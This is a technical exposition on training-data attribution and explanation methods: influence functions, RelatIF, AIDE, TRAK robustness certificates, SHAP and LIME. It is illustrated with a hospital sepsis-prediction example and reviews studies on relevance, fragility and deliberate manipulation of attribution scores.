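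relative influence = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)‖.

A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of its parameters, and divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Removing a mislabelled record would shift them by (3, 4), removing a typical record P by (1, 0), and removing another typical record Q by (0, 1). For a query with gradient (1, 0), the mislabelled record scores 3 and P scores 1. For a query with gradient (0, 1), the mislabelled record scores 4 and Q scores 1. The mislabelled record therefore ranks first for both queries. Relative scores divide each score by the length of the record's shift, so the ranking depends on the shift's direction and not its size. The mislabelled record's shift has length 5, which reduces its scores to 0.6 and 0.8. The shifts for P and Q have length 1, so both records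 keep their scores of 1 and rank first for their respective queries.

With the first version of RelatIF, the number of different top images for the 10,000 digits rose from 2,704 to 8,582, and the average probability of their labels rose to 0.93. For Vasyukov, the list became "Gasyukov", "Haryukov" and similar names. Barshan and colleagues also deleted the top image for each of 100 test digits and retrained. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 after deleting the image ranked first by ordinary influence and 0.0084 after deleting the one ranked first by RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. The parameters moved about ten times as far with ordinary influence as with RelatIF.

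A RelatIF score no longer estimates the effect of deleting a record, so the hospital couldn't present it as percentage points of risk. Deleting a record low on the list may have a larger effect than deleting the one at the top. Barshan and colleagues accept that the right list depends on the user, and that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see both lists. They leave it to a user study to test whether people find the new examples more useful.

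### Contrasting and varied examples

An outlier is sometimes the best explanation, particularly of another outlier. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, tested which methods would reveal an odd labelling rule by adding 110 French messages to a collection of text messages, with 88 labelled as spam and 22 as legitimate. The classifier they trained learned to treat French messages as spam. A good explanation for a new French message should list French spam among the supporting examples and legitimate French messages among the opposing ones.

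With ordinary influence functions, 93 per cent of the supporting examples and 91 per cent of the opposing examples were French messages of the expected kind. With RelatIF, the shares were 59 and 25 per cent. These messages, especially the minority of exceptions, had high losses because their labels conflicted, and RelatIF ranked them lower. RelatIF did even worse on two other planted rules.

Nematov and colleagues' method, AIDE, reached 99 and 90 per cent. It keeps only examples with unusually strong influence and divides them into four groups by effect and label.

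| | Former patient had sepsis | Former patient did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Record raises the woman's predicted risk | Support: resembles her | Support by contrast: shows how patients without sepsis differ from her |
| Record lowers her predicted risk | Oppose by contrast: shows how patients with sepsis differ from her | Oppose: resembles her |

A patient who stayed well can raise the woman's risk if the model learned from that patient that a low lactate is a good sign, since hers is not low. From each group, AIDE then picks a small set E of examples that maximizes

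Σ_{z∈E} (α |I(z, q)| + β · sim(z, q)) + γ · D(E),

where I is the influence, sim is the similarity between the example and the query, and D is one minus the average similarity among the chosen examples. The last term stops the list from filling up with near-copies.

The groups AIDE shows depend on why the user wants an explanation. It shows the two supporting groups for a prediction that seems correct, Support and Oppose for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. In one test, an image classifier had mistaken a fish for a dog. The supporting dog photographs all had people in them, while the fish photographs that supported the prediction by contrast had none. Nematov and colleagues then found that the classifier had made the same mistake with other photographs of fish and people. A doctor given a predicted risk of 71 per cent would probably be helped most by seeing Support and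 Oppose, which would put Patient A next to a similar patient who turned out not to have sepsis.

However, AIDE's success with the planted rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIDE gives similarity a weight of 0.8 and influence a weight of 0.2. French messages resemble each other whatever a classifier has learned, so a plain similarity search might also have done well, but the comparison didn't include one. The initial filter for strong influence reduces this problem, but giving more weight to similarity still makes the list of examples depend less on the model it is supposed to explain.

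### How redundancy hides influence

Suppose a model diagnoses each patient by copying the outcome of the single closest former patient. For one woman, the two closest records are identical, both from patients with sepsis, and the next closest patient did not have it. If the hospital deletes one of the duplicates, the other still determines the diagnosis, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. If the hospital deletes both, the diagnosis changes. Each zero is accurate, but adding them wrongly implies that the pair has no effect. If the archive holds only these three patients, Shapley values give each duplicate half of the credit.

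The sum of individual effects can also be too high. Suppose the model instead takes a majority vote of the three closest patients. Two of them had sepsis, and the fourth and fifth closest patients did not. Deleting either patient with sepsis reverses the diagnosis, so each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 2. Deleting both also reverses the diagnosis, so their combined effect is only 1.

The effect of removing two records is the effect of removing the first plus the effect of then removing the second. Adding their individual scores is correct only if the second effect doesn't depend on whether the first record is still there. This independence is built into influence functions, because the gradient of a group is the sum of its members' gradients. For example, fitting the single-number model again, this time to 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, gives a mean of 5.2. The formula estimates that removing one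 10 lowers the model by 0.96, so removing both lowers it by 1.92. Removing the first actually lowers it by 1.2 and removing the second by another 2, for a total of 3.2.

A large group of patients much like the woman may therefore be the main reason for the sepsis alert, while the screen first lists isolated records whose effect no other record duplicates. Common reasons for an alert are then less likely to appear on the screen than unusual ones.

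To study redundancy, Yu and colleagues trained a language model with four billion parameters on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They stated each fact in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents and measured what share of these documents each method found. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the query's wording but concerned other functions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

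Yu and colleagues found that the low share came from averaging over whole documents, not from each document having become dispensable. Only a few tokens (words or word fragments) in a document state the fact, and averaging dilutes their effect. For Grad-Dot, with 50 documents per fact and the imitations included, the share was 0.01. It rose to 0.30 when they counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, to 0.35 when they used log-odds gradients, and to 1.00 when they did both.

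The gradients therefore already contained the connection. High scores for all 50 documents are more relevant than low ones, but they may be less accurate estimates of the leave-one-out effect. The log-odds gradients improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on a separate benchmark, so they help with more than finding documents on the right subject.

### A controlled test of relevance

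Testing relevance properly requires knowing where a model got an ability. To establish this, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed from a training corpus every sentence they could find with a certain property. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what remained, and kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each question, they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

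The GPT-2-type models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical constructions, which the researchers tested with pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The other property was stating a fact that connects two entities, such as Paris and France. For each fact, the filter removed sentences that named both entities, and sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare in the corpus. A fact counted as known only if the model ranked the right answer first in all three wordings of the question.

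The table shows results for the largest grammar model and the two factual models. The fourth column gives the share of the top ten examples that have the property, for the best of three influence methods. The last column compares this with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they have in common with a query.

| Property removed | Accuracy with full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Top ten with the property | BM25 |
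|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
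| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

The removal worked for three of the constructions, lowering accuracy to about chance or below. It hardly affected sentences with "there", perhaps because the filter missed some or the construction is easy to learn. The 86 per cent figure therefore comes from the small part of the test set where the removal made a difference. Only 52 facts qualified for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia.

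BM25's perfect score is less impressive given that the ranking subtracts each training sentence's score for the wrong version of the test sentence from its score for the right version. The reflexive pairs differ by only one word, so BM25 is in effect searching for "himself", and nearly any sentence with that word has the property. For facts, the subtraction leaves only the answer, such as "France", so BM25 can no longer favour sentences that also mention Paris. Still, BM25 does not use the model, and it did much better than influence functions on one construction and equally well on another.

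The subtraction also helped the influence functions. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the right version alone, the results were similar for facts and two of the constructions, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation. Ordinary users have no matching wrong version to subtract and often don't know which answer is right, so they should expect results closer to those without the subtraction.

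With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19 per cent named both. To avoid favouring outliers, the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length, which ranks examples much as the second version of RelatIF does. This gives very short texts more weight, and 22 per cent of the top sentences had no finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

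Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant data on the whole, and that most of the other examples are indirectly relevant. For instance, a model could learn something about reflexives from "The boy hurt his knee", because "his" also has to match "boy". This is plausible, but they identified such cues by looking through the results and didn't retrain without them, so the experiment can't confirm that the cues contributed. The results for facts may be too pessimistic, because only sentences with both entities were counted as relevant, although the filter had also removed many with just one. Some of the sentences counted as irrelevant were therefore probably part of the evidence whose removal made the model lose the fact.

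K-FAC was the best method on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity without curvature was always the weakest. The researchers note that they used a single random seed and tested only small models of one architecture. They also scored a sample of about five million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

### Whether attribution methods agree

If several methods named the same training examples, a user would at least know that the list didn't depend on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models with up to eight billion parameters. The methods use gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) from a separate model, or shared words. For each model, the researchers compared the methods'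 scores for 1,000 random training documents.

Methods that rely on different information agreed little, largely regardless of the model used. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. Word matching often picked documents that shared a prompt template with the query, whereas the other methods more often picked documents with a similar type of task or answer. In a hospital, word matching on clinical notes could likewise return patients whose doctors had used the same form.

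Even among the gradient methods, simple gradient similarity and influence functions were barely correlated. Yet one method's scores could predict quite well which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of individual documents, and suggest it explains why different methods often do equally well in practice.

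High predictability may be less reassuring than it seems, because the prediction test can also succeed when two methods rank records in opposite orders. For each query, the test fits one weight to the difference between two scores, and a negative weight reverses the order. The test is therefore right 80 per cent of the time whether the methods order 80 per cent of pairs the same way or the opposite way. High predictability together with an average correlation near zero suggests that the two rankings are similar for some queries and roughly reversed for others. A record that one method lists as the strongest support could then be near the bottom of the other's list.

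So when the company that supplies the sepsis screen chooses an attribution method, it would partly decide which former patients the doctor sees. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that best fits the claim they want to make. A hospital could guard against this by having the supplier commit to a method before anyone has seen the lists it produces.

### Connecting the three patients to the woman

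The hospital could adapt the filtered-corpus experiment to test whether the model's prediction depends on cases like Patients A and B. Suppose the archive has 300 patients who developed an abdominal infection after bowel surgery. The developers remove all of them, retrain, and find that the woman's predicted risk falls from 71 to 52 per cent. Some of this fall is expected, because removing any 300 patients with sepsis makes sepsis rarer in the training data. The developers therefore train another model, this time removing 300 patients whose sepsis had other causes instead, and it predicts a risk of 66 per cent. The 14-point gap between the two models is large compared with the 3-point spread across seeds, so a few models of each kind would be enough to confirm it.

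The prediction then depends on patients of this kind, and the next step is to check whether the attribution method finds them. The 300 make up 0.75 per cent of the archive, so three names drawn at random would include two or more of them only about once in 6,000 tries. A single list could still include them by luck, so the developers should repeat the check for many alerts after bowel surgery.

They can also compute the scores for an invented patient with the same measurements who had a hip operation instead. If Patient A's score drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and Patient C's stays at 0.4, then A's place on the list depends on the bowel surgery and C's does not. A simpler check is to count how often each name appears for other patients. If Patient C is on the list for half of all alerts on the ward, the doctor learns nothing about this woman in particular from seeing the name.

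Even if A and B pass these checks, they are only two of 300 patients, and most of the others would be just as relevant. A description of the group might help the doctor more, along with the number of similar patients who had the same operation and did not develop an infection. A list of the strongest supporting examples leaves those patients out, but the doctor needs to know about them to judge whether a fast pulse and a slight fever two days after surgery are unusual.

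## Small changes to the query or the training data

The list of former patients can also change when the data change. A corrected laboratory result alters the query, and a corrected old record alters the training set. If the hospital doesn't retrain the model, a new lactate value affects the scores only through the query, and this effect is much easier to analyse than the effect of a changed record.

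### A slightly different query

In the influence formula, (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂), only the first gradient depends on the query q. The rest is a fixed vector for each training example z, the estimated shift in the parameters if that example were missing. A change in the query can therefore affect the influence scores only by changing the direction or length of the query's gradient.

A small turn in the query's gradient can change the ranking. Suppose that removing Patient A would shift a model's two parameters by (1, 0) and removing Patient B would shift them by (0, 1). If the query's gradient is (0.51, 0.49), A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.49, so A ranks first. Turning the gradient by just over two degrees, to (0.49, 0.51), changes each score by only 0.02 but moves B into first place.

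A change in the length of the query's gradient multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In logistic regression, this gradient is the query's input multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. If the model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.90 to 0.99 and the input hardly changes, every score falls to about a tenth of its old value.

With 40,000 records, near-ties in score are likely. If fifty records score between 0.38 and 0.40 for the woman with suspected sepsis, a slight change in the gradient's direction could replace Patient C with any of them. The doctor would see quite a different list, although the scores had barely changed. The hospital can find out how often this happens, without retraining the model, by varying the woman's measurements within the instruments' error and recomputing the scores.

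Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) first measured this effect, using images, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They took an Inception network that already recognized everyday objects and trained only its last layer to distinguish roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 photographs. They then altered 200 test photographs too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the predicted flower. When they chose the alterations to disrupt the explanation, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random alterations of similar size had much less effect, leaving the rank correlation at about 0.8.

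Part of the difference comes from the number of inputs. Suppose a network sums d inputs with equal weights, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, and each input changes by 0.01. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.01. If they all push the sum in the same direction, it moves by 0.01 × √d. That is almost 400 times as far for a photograph with 150,000 inputs, but only 6 times as far for a sepsis model with 36 measurements. Accidental errors in a patient's measurements are also more like the random alterations, so results on photographs probably overstate the danger in a hospital.

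Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the explanation method, because the method correctly describes the network's behaviour at each of the two inputs. Their experiment supports this. The network's last layer distinguishes two flowers, and the query's gradient is the feature vector from the earlier layers multiplied by the prediction error, so only a change in that vector's direction can reorder the training images. The network must therefore have represented two nearly identical photographs quite differently, and the influence scores reflected that difference.

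Nematov and colleagues list continuity, meaning similar explanations for similar inputs, among the desirable properties of example-based explanations. As with the decision tree that splits at 3, continuity is desirable only if the model treats the inputs alike. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that tests of feature attribution largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so they can measure a weakness in the network instead of one in the attribution method.

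If the network is the problem, the remedy is to train a different one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links how sensitive gradient-based feature attributions are to how sharply the network's output curves as its input changes. Earlier remedies include smoother activation functions and a training penalty on this curvature. A smoother network may help the doctor even if the old explanations were correct, because she can't do much with explanations that change with the last digit of a laboratory result.

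### Intervals for nearby training sets

A change in the training data is harder to analyse because it affects the parameters, both gradients, and the Hessian. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to bound its effect. They replace the single score with an interval that should contain the score for every training set close to the real one. This would be a robustness certificate, a proved bound on how much an explanation can change under a stated set of perturbations.

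They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that data must move to turn one dataset into another. For the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, changing the 10 to 9.6 moves a quarter of the data by 0.4, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1. Moving all four values up by 0.1 also gives a distance of 0.1. The set of perturbations contains every distribution within a chosen distance ε, called the radius.

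Nobody can retrain on every such distribution, so Li and colleagues use a first-order approximation called the sensitivity kernel. It gives the rate at which the score of example i changes when a little weight moves from the existing data to some point z′:

S(z′) = uᵀ(H_z′ − H)v + wᵀH_q v + uᵀH_i w,

where u, v and w are H⁻¹ multiplied by the loss gradients of the query, of example i and of z′. H_q, H_i and H_z′ are the second derivatives of the loss on each. The first term is the effect of the new point on the overall curvature. The other two arise because the new point moves the parameters, which changes the gradients of the query and of example i.

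The interval depends on how steeply S changes between neighbouring points. If L_S is its greatest slope, known as its Lipschitz constant, then moving a tenth of the data by a distance of 1 can change the score by at most about 0.1 × L_S. For all distributions within the radius, the interval is

score ± ε L_S,

with an error that should shrink in proportion to ε². (Li and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from the score and reverse its sign, which doesn't affect the argument.)

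For example, the model that fits a single number to 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives their mean, θ̂ = 4. For a query with correct value 5, the influence estimate for the 10 is (θ̂ − 5)(θ̂ − 10)/4 = 1.5. A dataset within a distance of 0.1 of the original can move the mean by at most 0.1. The slope of the estimate at θ̂ = 4 is −7/4, so the linear approximation gives an interval of 1.5 ± 0.175, or 1.325 to 1.675. The exact range is 1.3275 to 1.6775, so the approximation is off by only 0.0025 at each end.

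Li and colleagues also state that the interval contains the true leave-one-out effect if the radius is large enough to include the removal of one example. The largest distance between any two possible data points, divided by n, is a sufficient radius. If the values can lie anywhere between 1 and 10, this is 9/4 = 2.25, and the interval becomes −2.4 to 5.4. It contains the true effect of 4.0, but it also contains zero, so we can't tell from it whether the 10 helped. With 10,000 copies of each value, the required radius drops to 0.000225 and the interval extends less than 0.03 per cent of the score on either side. Such an interval is therefore much more useful for a large archive.

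Even for simple models, there are two reasons to be careful with the word "certified". First, the kernel that Li and colleagues call complete omits the change in the existing examples' curvature when the parameters move. This doesn't matter for squared error, where the curvature is constant, but in logistic regression the curvature depends on the predicted probabilities, so the omitted term is of the same order as the terms they include. Second, their algorithm estimates L_S by comparing pairs of training examples, but the perturbations can include points unlike any of them. The true slope may therefore be steeper, which would make the interval too narrow.

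### Why the bound fails in deep networks

In a neural network, a small change in the data can send training to a different minimum, and Li and colleagues accept that no local formula can predict this. They therefore turn to TRAK, which treats the network as linear around its trained parameters. In their notation the score is

τ(q, z) = φ(q)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z),

where φ is an example's gradient and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set, with a small constant λ added along the diagonal to make it invertible.

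The inverse of Q can make scores very sensitive to some small changes when the gradients vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose φ has two components and Q is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.0001. For a query with φ(q) = (1, 1), increasing a training example's first component by 0.01 raises its score by 0.01, while the same increase in its second component raises the score by 100. A bound that covers every small change has to allow for the second case, even if such a change hardly ever happens.

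Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained only its last layer, with 5,130 parameters, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The largest eigenvalue of Q was about 271,000 times the smallest, and they report that this imbalance inflates the bound by a factor of 10,000 or more. They counted the ranking of two training examples as certified if the examples' intervals didn't overlap. With Euclidean distance, the intervals overlapped for every pair, so they could certify no rankings.

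The factor of 10,000 partly reflects the choice of λ = 0.0001, because the amplification in the weakest direction can't exceed 1/λ, which is 10,000 here. With λ = 0.001, it could not have exceeded 1,000.

Their remedy is to measure distance relative to how much the gradients normally vary:

d(z, z′) = √[(φ(z) − φ(z′))ᵀ Q⁻¹ (φ(z) − φ(z′))].

This is called the Natural metric. In the two-component example, a change of 0.01 in the first component counts as a distance of 0.01, while the same change in the second counts as a distance of 1. A radius of 0.01 then permits the second component to change by only 0.0001, which changes the score by 1 instead of 100. The same idea makes sense for medical measurements, since a change of 0.1 is trivial in heart rate but can be serious in blood pH.

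The greatest slope under this metric has a simple bound:

L ≤ 2 √SI(q) · √SI(z) · R, with SI(z) = φ(z)ᵀ Q⁻¹ φ(z),

where R is the largest value of √SI in the training set. SI is called self-influence because it is the score an example would receive if it were also the query. The interval, which Li and colleagues call Natural W-TRAK, is the TRAK score plus or minus εL. On CIFAR-10, L fell from 77.1 million with Euclidean distance to 1.01 million with the Natural metric, a factor of 76, and the share of certified pairs rose from 0 to 68.7 per cent.

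### What the 68.7 per cent covers

The intervals are centred on the same TRAK scores under the Natural metric as under Euclidean distance, but they cover a different set of perturbations. A radius of 0.01 allows different changes to the data in each metric, and the Natural metric severely restricts the changes that had made the Euclidean bound useless. The rise from 0 to 68.7 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the scores have become more robust to any particular change, although Li and colleagues write that the Natural metric stabilizes attribution.

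The new set may still be better. If future records vary in much the same way as past ones, large changes are unlikely in a direction where the gradients have hardly varied, and a bound that allows for them is needlessly pessimistic. But a new laboratory analyser or a new group of patients could produce such changes, which is also when a hospital would most want to know whether its explanations still hold.

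The percentage also depends on the radius, which Li and colleagues don't state for this result. As the radius approaches zero, the intervals shrink to points and every pair without an exact tie counts as certified. At L = 1.01 million, a radius of 0.001 extends the interval about 1,010 on either side of the score, and a radius of 0.00001 extends it about 10. Without the radius, a reader can't tell whether the 68.7 per cent allows for the removal of even one training image.

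An average over pairs also reveals little about the records at the top of a list. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the record's self-influence, and records with high scores often have high self-influence. Patients A and B could easily be one of the 31.3 per cent of pairs without a certificate. In that case the method couldn't guarantee their order, but the order might still be stable, because a change in the data may move both scores in the same direction.

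The certificate's most serious restriction is that it keeps the network's weights fixed. The nearby datasets change Q, but the gradients φ still come from the model already trained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, states that influence functions don't certify robustness and that their linear approximation can fail when retraining moves the parameters far. Natural W-TRAK's certificate applies to the linearized model, so it doesn't cover that failure or a new random seed. The experiment avoids most of this problem by training only the last layer, whose loss has no separate local minima.

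The reported interval can also be too narrow for unusual queries. If the woman's measurements are unlike those of any former patient, her self-influence may be extremely high, and the interval should then be very wide. Li and colleagues cap the query's self-influence at twice the highest value in the training set. This narrows the interval, although they call it conservative. If her self-influence is 100 times the cap, the reported interval is only a tenth as wide as the theorem requires. It would then falsely reassure a doctor about the patients whose explanations are least stable.

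Finally, a score with a narrow interval can still be inaccurate. On handwritten digits, removing the images that the method ranked highest raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the highest-ranked images didn't consistently lower the accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to outliers, hard cases and wrong labels among those images. The limitations they state are narrower than these problems. They mention the computation needed to obtain gradients for very large models, and leave changes in the data at the time of use and attribution methods other than TRAK to future work.

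### Self-influence and wrong labels

Records with high self-influence are worth inspecting because they tend to have wider intervals, which makes their scores the least certain. Li and colleagues also tested whether such records tend to be mislabelled. They changed 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels and ranked all 50,000 images by self-influence. The ranking reached an AUROC of 0.970, so a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97 per cent of the time. The top 20 per cent of the ranking contained 94.1 per cent of the mislabelled images.

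Li and colleagues identify self-influence with leverage, a classical measure of how unusual an example's inputs are. Leverage can't fully explain the result, because changing a label doesn't alter the image. In the single-number model, if φ is the gradient of the model's output, it is 1 for every training value, so all four have a self-influence of 1 and the 10 doesn't stand out. If φ is the gradient of the loss, as in the paper's account of its implementation, it also depends on the error. With λ set to zero, the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 then have self-influences of 0.72, 0.32, 0.08 and 2.88.

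Wrong labels may therefore have stood out mainly because the model predicted them badly. Ranking the images by their loss is much simpler and might have worked nearly as well, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison. Random label changes are probably also easier to find than a hospital's real errors, which tend to involve patients whose diagnosis was unclear.

The detector would also be less precise in an archive with fewer mistakes. In the experiment, 47 per cent of the images in the top 20 per cent had wrong labels. If 1 per cent of the hospital's 40,000 records were wrong and the detector had the same error rates, staff would have to check about 5,000 records to find 376 mistakes, or roughly one in thirteen. This could still be worthwhile, as long as they don't delete the flagged records that turn out to be correct. Many of those would belong to patients with rare conditions,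 and the model has few other examples of these to learn from.

### People who gain from a score

The changes discussed so far were accidental or were worst cases in a calculation. Once a score determines who gets paid or how fair a model appears, some people have a reason to change the score deliberately. Depending on their role, they may be able to alter the data they supply, the model the scores come from, or their part in a jointly trained model.

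*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who periodically updates a model and pays for the 100 training examples with the highest scores for each test case. One data supplier makes small changes to the data before handing them over. The table shows this supplier's share of the payments in experiments where the supplier could see only the predictions of an earlier version of the model.

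| Data and model | Attribution method | Share with original data | Share after deliberate changes | Share after random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% | 0.97% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% | 1.17% |
| Small digit images, multilayer perceptron | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% | 1.25% |
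| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% | – |

Wang and colleagues describe these results as inflation "ranging from 185% to as much as 643%". The percentages are the new share divided by the old one, so the payments rose to between 1.9 and 6.4 times their original level. For the ResNet-18, random changes of the same size raised the share by about a third, which makes the effect of the deliberate changes look smaller. On the handwritten digits, random changes had almost no effect.

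The person who trains the model and calculates the scores has even more control. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, kept the data fixed and changed only the model, a linear classifier on top of features from an existing image network. Across three datasets, they moved a chosen training image to first place in 64 to 88 per cent of attempts, while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also proved that for some combinations of training and test data, no logistic regression can rank a particular example near the top.

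They also tested a fairness application, where a developer reweights training examples using their influence scores to train a fairer model. Manipulated scores made the gap between groups in the final model up to 16 per cent wider at similar accuracy, so an auditor who checks only accuracy would miss the wider gap. Even without manipulation, equally accurate models can have quite different influential examples, as K and Søgaard found by changing the random seed.

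Hospitals that can't share records may train a model together, with each keeping its own data and sending only updates to a central server. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with ten participants, using Shapley values to divide the credit. In one experiment with CIFAR-10, a participant's share of the credit rose from 0.055 to 0.168, moving it from last place to second. Across nine combinations of data and network, the participant rose from last to between second and seventh. Participants who already ranked high gained little.

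Some of that extra credit may have been deserved. In one of the nine combinations, the joint model's accuracy rose from 70.1 to 77.2 per cent, and a participant who improves the model that much has arguably earned a higher score. In another, accuracy fell from 64.5 to 60.1 per cent, which makes the higher score harder to defend. Gao and colleagues tested Shapley values and leave-one-out effects only for whole participants, so their results don't show how influence scores for single records would behave.

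Safeguards are at an early stage, and Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed for this purpose. They tried a standard filter that discards unusual updates, but it identified the manipulating participant less often than picking one of the ten at random. For payments to data suppliers, *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proposes scoring clusters of related data, supported by evidence about their origin, so that a supplier gains less by appearing under several names. It also proves that no method can both divide credit exactly as Shapley values do and be completely immune to false identities. *FedMark-FM* (2026) groups duplicates, discounts redundant data and uses hidden safety tests, and it gives bounds on when common manipulations stop being profitable.

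None of these payment schemes would protect the doctor reading the sepsis screen, because the company that supplies the model also produces the list. Yadav and colleagues suggest two safeguards that fit this case better. The company could prove cryptographically that it trained the model honestly, which it can do without revealing the patients' records. Alternatively, an auditor could check whether the model is at a local minimum of its training loss, as the influence formula assumes. This check suits a logistic regression trained to convergence, but an honestly trained neural network could fail it if its developer stopped training early.

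## Explanations from sampled data compared with proofs about the model

The sepsis screen could also explain its alert by scoring the woman's own measurements instead of listing former patients. LIME and SHAP compute such scores by running the model on artificial inputs, so the scores depend partly on how those inputs are generated. Morales and colleagues object to this dependence and recommend proofs about the trained model instead.

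### How LIME and SHAP use data

LIME approximates the model near the query with a much simpler one. A program makes perhaps 1,000 variations x₁, …, xₙ of the query q and records the model's output f(xⱼ) for each. As Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) describe in *S-LIME*, it then fits a linear model g that minimizes

Σⱼ π(q, xⱼ) (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))²,

where the weight π shrinks as a variation gets further from the query. To keep the explanation short, g may use only a few features, and the explanation consists of those features and their weights in g.

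Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts a risk of 71 per cent above 2.5 mmol/L and 40 per cent otherwise. The woman's lactate is 2.6. If LIME samples the values 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.0 and weights them equally, the fitted line rises by 46.5 percentage points per mmol/L. With the values 1.6, 2.1, 3.1 and 3.6, it rises by only 18.6. If all the samples lie between 2.55 and 2.75, the line is flat and lactate seems to have no effect. Each is the best-fitting line for its samples, but the model's prediction jumps once, at 2.5 mmol/L, and is flat everywhere else. Morales and colleagues point out that nobody knows the correct size of the neighbourhood to sample, so a person has to choose it.

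SHAP applies the Shapley formula to the query's features instead of to training examples. For any group of features, it keeps the query's values for that group, fills in the other features from a set of background patients, and averages the model's outputs. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over all the groups it could be added to. The values add up to the difference between the query's prediction and the average prediction for the background patients.

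The choice of background patients can change a SHAP value completely. Take a model with two yes-or-no features, raised lactate (l) and fast pulse (p), which predicts

risk = 11 + 20l + 10p + 30lp.

The woman has both, so her risk is 71 per cent. The next table gives the calculation for two sets of background patients.

| | Background: neither finding | Background: raised lactate only |
|---|---|---|
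| Average risk, both features filled in | 11 | 31 |
| Her lactate, pulse filled in | 31 | 31 |
| Her pulse, lactate filled in | 21 | 71 |
| Both her own values | 71 | 71 |
| SHAP value of lactate | 35 | 0 |
| SHAP value of pulse | 25 | 40 |

With the healthier background, adding her lactate first raises the risk by 20 points, and adding it after her pulse raises it by 50. Its SHAP value is the average, 35. With the other background, her lactate never makes a difference because everyone in that background also has raised lactate.

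Both results are correct, because lactate distinguishes the woman from patients with normal readings but not from patients who all have raised lactate. A SHAP value is incomplete without its background set, since the doctor needs to know which comparison the screen uses.

Sampling can add a separate error. If the archive contains equal numbers of both kinds of patient, the SHAP value of lactate is 17.5. A program that draws only ten background patients at random will typically be off by about 5.5 points. Drawing more patients reduces this error but doesn't show which archive is the right one.

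### Repeated runs for one patient

Zhou and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanation varies when the model and the patient stay the same. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the breast-cancer data that Morales and colleagues also use. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case. Each run used 1,000 variations of that case and was limited to five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs.

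Their remedy, S-LIME, increases the number of variations until the choice of features is unlikely to change. Whenever LIME is about to add a feature, a statistical test compares the two best candidates. If n variations give a test value z and the test requires z*, the program needs about

n′ = n (z*/z)²

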